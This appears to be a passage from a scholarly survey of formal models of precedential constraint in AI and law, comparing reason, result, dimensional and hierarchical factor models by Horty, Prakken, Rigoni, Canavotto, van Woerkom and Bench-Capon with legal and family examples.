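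A rule that combines the two caps, such as {months ≤ 24, income ≤ 75%}, meets neither alternative. The earlier taxpayer stayed for 30 months and so does not satisfy it, and {months ≤ 12} does not entail it because a short stay implies nothing about income. Under this definition, a court could avoid the precedent simply by adding the income share to its rule. Thölke's wording may be looser than Horty's, since Prakken reports that the revised model does avoid the counterintuitive result. Applying the two alternatives separately to each magnitude factor in U would block the joint rule, because the precedent's facts satisfy the cap on income and R̄ entails the cap on months.

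Even so, the revision has an advantage over the 2019 repairs. As in the original model, a decision only has to be consistent with past rankings, and Horty does not need a list of acceptable thresholds. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty 2025) takes the same approach. Chapter 7, "Dimensions and magnitudes", first generalises the original definition to facts that come in degrees, then refines the priority ordering itself to deal with the resulting difficulty.

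### When nobody knows which side a value favours

Prakken objected to all these accounts on the practical ground that a court need not state which side each value favours. In the precedent, the taxpayer had 30 months and 60%, and the court found a change. Both values may have favoured a change, or one may have favoured it and outweighed the other, and the answer may vary with the rest of the case. Rissland and Ashley had earlier remarked that the judge, not the system's builder, should decide which side a value favours. The objection is strongest against Rigoni's account, which requires switching points that hold across all cases. It is weaker against Horty's account, because his magnitude factors belong to individual decisions, but the analyst still has to find a reference value and a side in each decision.

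Nobody disputes that more months and a higher foreign share make a change more plausible. Prakken therefore proposed two models that use only this order.

In the first, a rule sets a threshold on *every* dimension, and no threshold can be more favourable to the winner than the actual facts. The precedent's rule becomes "at least 12 months and at least 60%", with the income figure taken from the facts. A later case that meets both thresholds must be decided the same way, and the new taxpayer, with 24 months and 75%, meets them. The result model is the special case in which every threshold equals the actual value.

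In the second model, a rule may set thresholds on only some dimensions, and the others do not affect whether the precedent binds. The precedent's rule is then only the threshold the court stated, "at least 12 months". This rule also requires a finding of change in the new case.

Neither model has opposing reasons to rank, so Prakken needs another notion of consistency, under which no possible case may require opposite outcomes. Suppose one court has held that 8 months with 60% is not enough. A later court that finds a change after 15 months with 60% cannot rule that 7 months would have been enough at that share, because a taxpayer with 8 months and 60% would then have to both win and lose.

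The drawback of the simpler models appears when the new taxpayer's income share falls from 75% to 50% while the stay remains 24 months, so both values are weaker than in the precedent.

| Model | 24 months, 75% | 24 months, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Result model | court is free | court is free |
| Horty 2019, unrepaired | court is free | court is free |
| Horty 2019, separated rules | change forced | court is free |
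| Rigoni | change forced | free only if 50% favours no change |
| Horty 2020, as Thölke states it | free only through a joint rule | court is free |
| Prakken, thresholds on all dimensions | change forced | court is free |
| Prakken, thresholds on some dimensions | change forced | change forced |

Prakken's second model forces a change, even though a court might well regard the lower income share as an exception to the 12-month rule. Under that model, a precedent binds in every later case that meets its thresholds, whatever else is true of the case. Horty's model was meant to explain a court's power to distinguish a precedent by pointing to a new fact, but Prakken's second model removes that power.

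The first model preserves that power but applies the precedent too narrowly, because it treats every fact on which the court was silent as a condition of the ruling. Someone who spent ten years abroad and earned 59% of their income there could not rely on the precedent, even though the court had said that 12 months suffice.

Rigoni's account can treat the two income shares differently, but only if someone has fixed the switching point. If every share below 60% favours no change, the court may distinguish the precedent. In another of Prakken's illustrations, shares of 60% or more favour a change, shares of 30% or less favour no change, and those in between favour neither side. The court then cannot cite a share of 50% to distinguish the precedent, so it must decide for a change.

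Prakken considers two ways of loosening the second model. If a less favourable value outside the rule is enough to distinguish the precedent, the second model turns into the first. If *any* value outside the rule is enough, a court could distinguish the precedent because the new taxpayer earned 75% abroad, which is absurd when a higher share supports a change. As a compromise for future work, he suggests letting the analyst choose whether to record which side a value favours. Recording that 60% favours a change would stop a court from citing a higher share as a reason against one, and the analyst could leave the direction open for values where it is less certain.

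## Decisions reached in several steps

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer may conduct a reasonable search for weapons if the officer reasonably believes that a suspect is armed and dangerous. Later courts had to decide which facts justify such a belief. In *Pennsylvania v. Mimms* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a bulge in Mimms's jacket allowed the officer to conclude that he was armed. Flat models such as Horty's cannot record this finding separately or determine whether it binds a later court.

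Rigoni's 2015 paper deals with the problem by distinguishing simple reasons from complex ones. Judges can readily recognise a *simple* reason, such as the bulge. A *complex* reason, such as the officer's belief, is further from the bare facts, and a court infers it from simple reasons. The two decisions become two rules:

- {visible-bulge} → believed-armed
- {reasonable-search, believed-armed} → prosecution

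Each complex reason has its own priority ordering, which compares the simple reasons for that finding with the simple reasons against it. A single ordering for the whole case would not work, because a party can win on one finding and lose on another, as the states did in *Lemon*. After *Mimms*, a judge who finds that there was a visible bulge must also accept the officer's belief, unless the suspect can cite a reason against it that was absent from *Mimms*. Without such rules, earlier findings are only persuasive. A judge might read old nuisance cases to learn whether a business 15 feet from a home counts as "close", but would be free to disagree with them.

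A jury's findings should not bind anyone in later cases, because juries neither follow precedents nor create them. In accident cases, a jury usually decides whether the defendant was negligent, but sometimes the judge decides the question as a matter of law. The analyst should therefore extract a rule about negligence only from the judge's rulings. Rigoni admits having no way to build this restriction into the model.

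Rigoni also considered making the upper rules strict, as in Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program by Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley that predicts the outcomes of trade-secrets cases. IBP connects the main *issues* in a claim to the outcome by strict logic. On this design, a statute that failed any part of the *Lemon* test would always be unconstitutional. Rigoni liked the idea but kept the upper rules open to exceptions, because the Supreme Court had set the test aside in other cases besides *Lee v. Weisman*. In *Kiryas Joel* (1994) the Court asked instead whether the government had been neutral between religions, and in *Cutter v. Wilkinson* (2005) it upheld a law on other grounds after the lower courts had relied on *Lemon*. With strict rules, the analyst would have to draw up a new set of issues after each such decision, as if it were a landmark. This is a good reason to allow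 exceptions where courts apply a test unevenly, but a weaker one where a claim has fixed elements and a plaintiff who fails to prove one of them loses.

### Two hierarchical models

Two papers from a 2023 conference allow decisions with any number of steps. Both use a *factor hierarchy* like the one in CATO, with basic factors at the bottom, *intermediate factors* (findings that courts infer from more basic ones) above them, and the outcome at the top. Each link shows that one factor supports or opposes another.

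In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), Canavotto and Horty extend the reason model so that a court justifies its decision by a chain of smaller decisions. Each of these ranks the reason for a finding above the reasons against it. The precedents force an outcome if every chain that leads to the opposite outcome would contradict an earlier ranking at some step.

The other model extends the result model and has no stated reasons. According to van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, a case base forces a finding *p* in a new case if the court has already made that finding there. It also forces *p* if *p* is not a basic factor and some precedent that contains *p* meets two conditions:

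1. Every factor that directly supports *p* in the precedent is also present, or forced, in the new case.
2. Every factor that directly opposes *p* and is present, or forced, in the new case was also present in the precedent.

The definition is recursive because it uses the word "forced". To settle one finding, the court may first have to settle the findings below it, until it reaches basic factors, which depend on the facts alone. The same test applies to a finding that *p* is absent, with support and opposition swapped.

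Suppose security measures support the finding that the information was a trade secret, and disclosure opposes it. Deception supports the finding that the defendant used improper means. Both findings support the plaintiff.

| | First precedent | Second precedent | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| measures | yes | yes | yes |
| disclosed | no | yes | yes |
| deceived | yes | no | yes |
| Trade secret | yes | yes | undecided |
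| Improper means | yes | no | undecided |
| Winner | plaintiff | defendant | undecided |

The first precedent forces the finding of improper means, because the new case also involves deception. It does not force the finding of a trade secret, since the new plaintiff disclosed the information and the earlier one did not. The second precedent forces that finding, because the court there found a trade secret despite a disclosure. The new case has both findings that supported the plaintiff in the first precedent, so the plaintiff must win.

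The flat result model leaves the court free because disclosure distinguishes the new case from the first precedent, and the defendant won the second. In the hierarchical model, a case that the defendant won can help a later plaintiff, because its separate findings also count as precedent.

Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to the flat result model when there are no intermediate factors. They also prove that, unlike in the flat model, a new precedent can release a court from a decision that earlier precedents forced. In their counterexample, a precedent forces a win for a plaintiff whose trade secret is also known or available to others. A court in another dispute then treats such information as legitimately obtainable. This finding carries over to the new case and gives the defendant a point that the first precedent lacked. That seems legally right, but a lawyer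 who has found a matching precedent must therefore also check later rulings on every finding it involves.

The same researchers combined their hierarchy with dimensions in *Hierarchical a Fortiori Reasoning with Dimensions* (2023). In this version, precedents set upper and lower limits on how strongly a finding holds. The later journal version, *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (2025), returns to the choice between result and reason models. According to Prakken and van Woerkom's *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025), it argues that the result model is better suited to explaining machine-learned decisions.

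### Ice cream, with and without the hierarchy

To compare their hierarchical model with the original reason model, Canavotto and Horty *flatten* each case. They delete the intermediate factors, link every basic factor directly to the outcome it favours, and trace the court's final reason back to the basic factors behind it. Their example concerns two parents, Jack and Jo, who want to be consistent about giving their children ice cream:

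- Folding clothes and making the bed support the finding that a child tidied the room, and throwing toys opposes it. A tidy room supports the finding that the child behaved at home.
- Inattention in class and interrupting the teacher support the finding that the child misbehaved at school, and handing in homework opposes it.
- Good behaviour at home favours ice cream, and misbehaviour at school counts against it.

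Emma has folded her clothes but thrown her toys on the floor, and she has handed in her homework but been inattentive. Jo finds that Emma behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and lets her have ice cream because home matters more. Max then asks Jack for ice cream after making his bed and interrupting his teacher. Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school, so Jack must agree under the hierarchical model. In the flat model, Jo's decision only ranks {folded} above {threw-toys, inattentive}. Max did none of these things, so Jack may refuse.

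Flattening can also impose a constraint that the hierarchical model does not. Suppose Emma folded her clothes, was inattentive and handed in her homework. Jo decides that the homework made up for the inattention, so that Emma did not misbehave at school, and gives her ice cream for behaving at home. Max folded his clothes and was inattentive, but handed in no homework. In the hierarchical model Jack may refuse Max ice cream, because Max did misbehave at school and Jo never had to weigh such misbehaviour against good behaviour at home. Flattening turns Jo's decision into a ranking of {folded} above {inattentive}, which forces Jack to give Max ice cream.

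Trevor Bench-Capon, Horty's co-author on the 2012 paper, attributes this second result to the flattening. Jo never compared folded clothes with inattention, because the homework had already cancelled the inattention. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* (2023), he therefore takes the flat reason to be {folded, homework}. Max handed in no homework, so Jo's decision does not constrain Jack, and the two models agree.

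Canavotto and Horty reply that homework is not a reason for ice cream, since parents expect it. They call it an *enabler*, a term from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, because it allows folded clothes to justify ice cream without itself counting in favour of ice cream. They concede that the flat reason model cannot represent enablers, and suggest that it might be refined to do so.

Bench-Capon has since objected that enablers add nothing to the logic, because "if the homework is done, then folded clothes earn ice cream" is equivalent to "if the homework is done and the clothes are folded, the child earns ice cream". The equivalence holds for ordinary conditionals, and it is enough to free Jack in Max's case. But the reason model lets a court cite any subset of the factors that favor the winning side. If homework is one of those factors, a parent could give ice cream for homework alone, which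 the original hierarchy rules out.

### Constraint issue by issue

Bench-Capon does not want to return to one-step reasoning. With Katie Atkinson, he had already proposed that precedents should bind on each issue separately. In Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), *Precedential Constraint*, the issues in a trade-secrets claim come from the Restatement of Torts, and strict rules connect them:

- The plaintiff wins if and only if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it.
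- Information is a trade secret if and only if it is valuable and the plaintiff kept it secret.
- Misappropriation requires either improper means or the use of information obtained in a confidential relationship.

Real cases, taken out of historical order, illustrate the benefit of comparing cases issue by issue. In *National Instrument Labs v. Hycel*, the plaintiff had disclosed information during negotiations, but the defendant knew that it was confidential, and the plaintiff won on the issue of a confidential relationship. In *K & G Oil Tool v. G & G Fishing Tool*, others could have reverse-engineered the product, but the product was unique, and the plaintiff won on the issue of value. *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* involved both disputes. When *Mason* is compared as a whole with either precedent, it contains a new factor for the defendant, so the flat reason model leaves the court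 free to decide for either side. But the two precedents settle both disputes if each issue is compared separately, and since nobody contested the remaining issues, the plaintiff must win.

The opinion in *Mason* fits this approach. The court cited three precedents on whether the information could be a trade secret, and discussed only the parts that dealt with that question. Bench-Capon and Atkinson also note that IBP, which works with issues, reached a prediction in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a system that considered whole cases. These percentages measure how often the systems could give an answer, not how often a court would have been bound to give the same one.

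The choice of issues affects the results. The opinion in *Mason* suggests that security measures, not uniqueness, outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering, but the analysis that Bench-Capon and Atkinson use assigns security measures to a different issue. They also observe that finer issues would constrain more decisions, and that CATO's intermediate factors could serve as such issues.

### Are intermediate findings part of the law?

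Bench-Capon later argued against that last idea in *A Note on Hierarchical Constraints* (2023), which Canavotto and Horty quote. He argues that issues come from legislation, leading cases or authoritative commentaries, and judges have to resolve them, whereas the intermediate factors in CATO come from the people who built the program, and nothing suggests that judges would recognise them.

By this standard, the officer's belief in *Terry* is an issue, because the Supreme Court made it part of the legal test. So Bench-Capon could accept that *Mimms* binds later courts on that issue. The dispute is about findings that fall between the basic facts and issues of this kind.

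Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about trade-secrets law. They write that they are not lawyers and want to understand normative reasoning in general, including in ethics and in explanations of AI decisions. This is a large concession, because the model began as an account of the common law. Their other, stronger reply is that precedents about *basic* factors also have little force unless courts broadly agree on what those factors are, and that people often agree just as well on intermediate ones. For example, folding clothes and making the bed are interchangeable in an argument because both help to tidy a room. The intermediate factor explains why they are interchangeable, and a list of basic factors leaves that out.

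Bench-Capon agrees that intermediate factors explain decisions, but he has a second objection to letting them constrain later decisions. Different basic factors can establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths. In *Mason* the plaintiff had taken security measures and the product was open to reverse engineering, and the information still counted as valuable. One could infer from this that protection outweighs availability. But that ranking would have forced the wrong result in *MBL v. Diekman*, where the plaintiff had also taken security measures but lost because competitors already knew the information. The rankings of basic factors are consistent, because security measures can outweigh the possibility of reverse engineering without outweighing competitors' actual knowledge.

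He concludes that a ranking of intermediate factors is safe only after courts have decided the relevant combinations of basic factors, and by then the basic rankings are enough. The intermediate factors still help explain *MBL*, where the real question was whether the protection was sufficient given how available the information was.

### A reply using dimensions

Canavotto and Horty did not answer the point about strength. Prakken and van Woerkom answer it for the hierarchical result models, using Bench-Capon's own version of the family example. In this version Max asks first. He has folded his clothes and been inattentive, and Jo gives him ice cream. Emma has made her bed and interrupted her teacher, and Bench-Capon thinks Jack may refuse her.

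When factors can only be present or absent, the answer depends on what Jack has already found. If he has made no finding about Emma's room, the test uses the lower-level factor of folded clothes. Emma folded none, so Jack is free to decide either way. If he has found that she tidied her room, Max's case forces him to give her ice cream, however badly she behaved at school. Prakken and van Woerkom concede that this version cannot express how much worse interrupting is than inattention.

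They argue that Bench-Capon is really treating tidiness and behaviour as dimensions. In their dimensional version, higher numbers are better for the child:

| | Max | Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Folded clothes | yes | no |
| Made bed | no | yes |
| Inattentive | yes | no |
| Interrupted teacher | no | yes |
| Tidied room | 2 | 3 |
| Behaved at home | 2 | 3 |
| Behaved at school | 3 | undecided |
| Ice cream | yes | undecided |

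Max's case forces Jack to give Emma ice cream only if her behaviour is at least as good as Max's both at home and at school. Her behaviour at home meets this condition, since its value is 3 and Max's is 2. Her behaviour at school has no value yet, so the test compares the basic facts below it. Emma interrupted her teacher and Max did not. His case therefore does not guarantee her a value of at least 3 at school, and Jack may refuse. If she had merely been inattentive, like Max, the precedent would have guaranteed that value and forced Jack to give her ice cream.

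The reply also works for *Mason* and *MBL*. The protection in *MBL* is at least as strong as in *Mason*, because both plaintiffs took security measures. But competitors already knew the information in *MBL*, so *Mason* does not limit how seriously the court may take the information's availability. The court can find for the defendant, as the real court did.

However, the flat result model gives the same answer in *MBL*, because the competitors' knowledge is a new factor for the defendant, so the intermediate findings add no constraint there. They do add some when Emma is merely inattentive, but only because Prakken and van Woerkom assign her room a 3. No precedent compares a made bed with folded clothes. If the values for her room and her behaviour at home were left open, the test would again go down to folded clothes, and Jack would be free. He would also be free if he gave her room a 1.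 The precedents in this example don't determine the grade, so a court that dislikes a precedent could avoid it by grading low.

Prakken and van Woerkom point out that basic factors also vary in strength. Bribing an employee, for example, may matter more or less depending on exactly what the defendant did. Bench-Capon's objection therefore applies to the flat result model too. This weakens his case for preferring basic factors but does not supply the missing grades of strength.

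Bench-Capon is unlikely to accept the dimensional version in any case. *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2023) places dimensions at an earlier stage, where a court decides which factors apply. CATO, for example, has one factor for disclosure to outsiders and another for disclosure in public, because publication helps a defendant more than a dozen disclosures do, but a hundred disclosures do not. Misbehaviour and serious misbehaviour could likewise be separate factors. Prakken and van Woerkom answer that this brings back the problem of choosing cut-off points.

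They also question whether intermediate factors can explain decisions without constraining them. A parent who justifies one decision by saying that the child tidied the room should apply that idea consistently to the next child. This is a reasonable demand on explanations, but it does not show that a court would breach precedent by failing to meet it.

The dimensional reply is not yet available for Canavotto and Horty's model, because nobody has formulated a dimensional version of the hierarchical reason model. Prakken and van Woerkom say they lack the expertise to judge whether the dimensional result model describes the common law correctly, but they defend it as an account of rational decision-making in any legal system that treats intermediate concepts as relevant.
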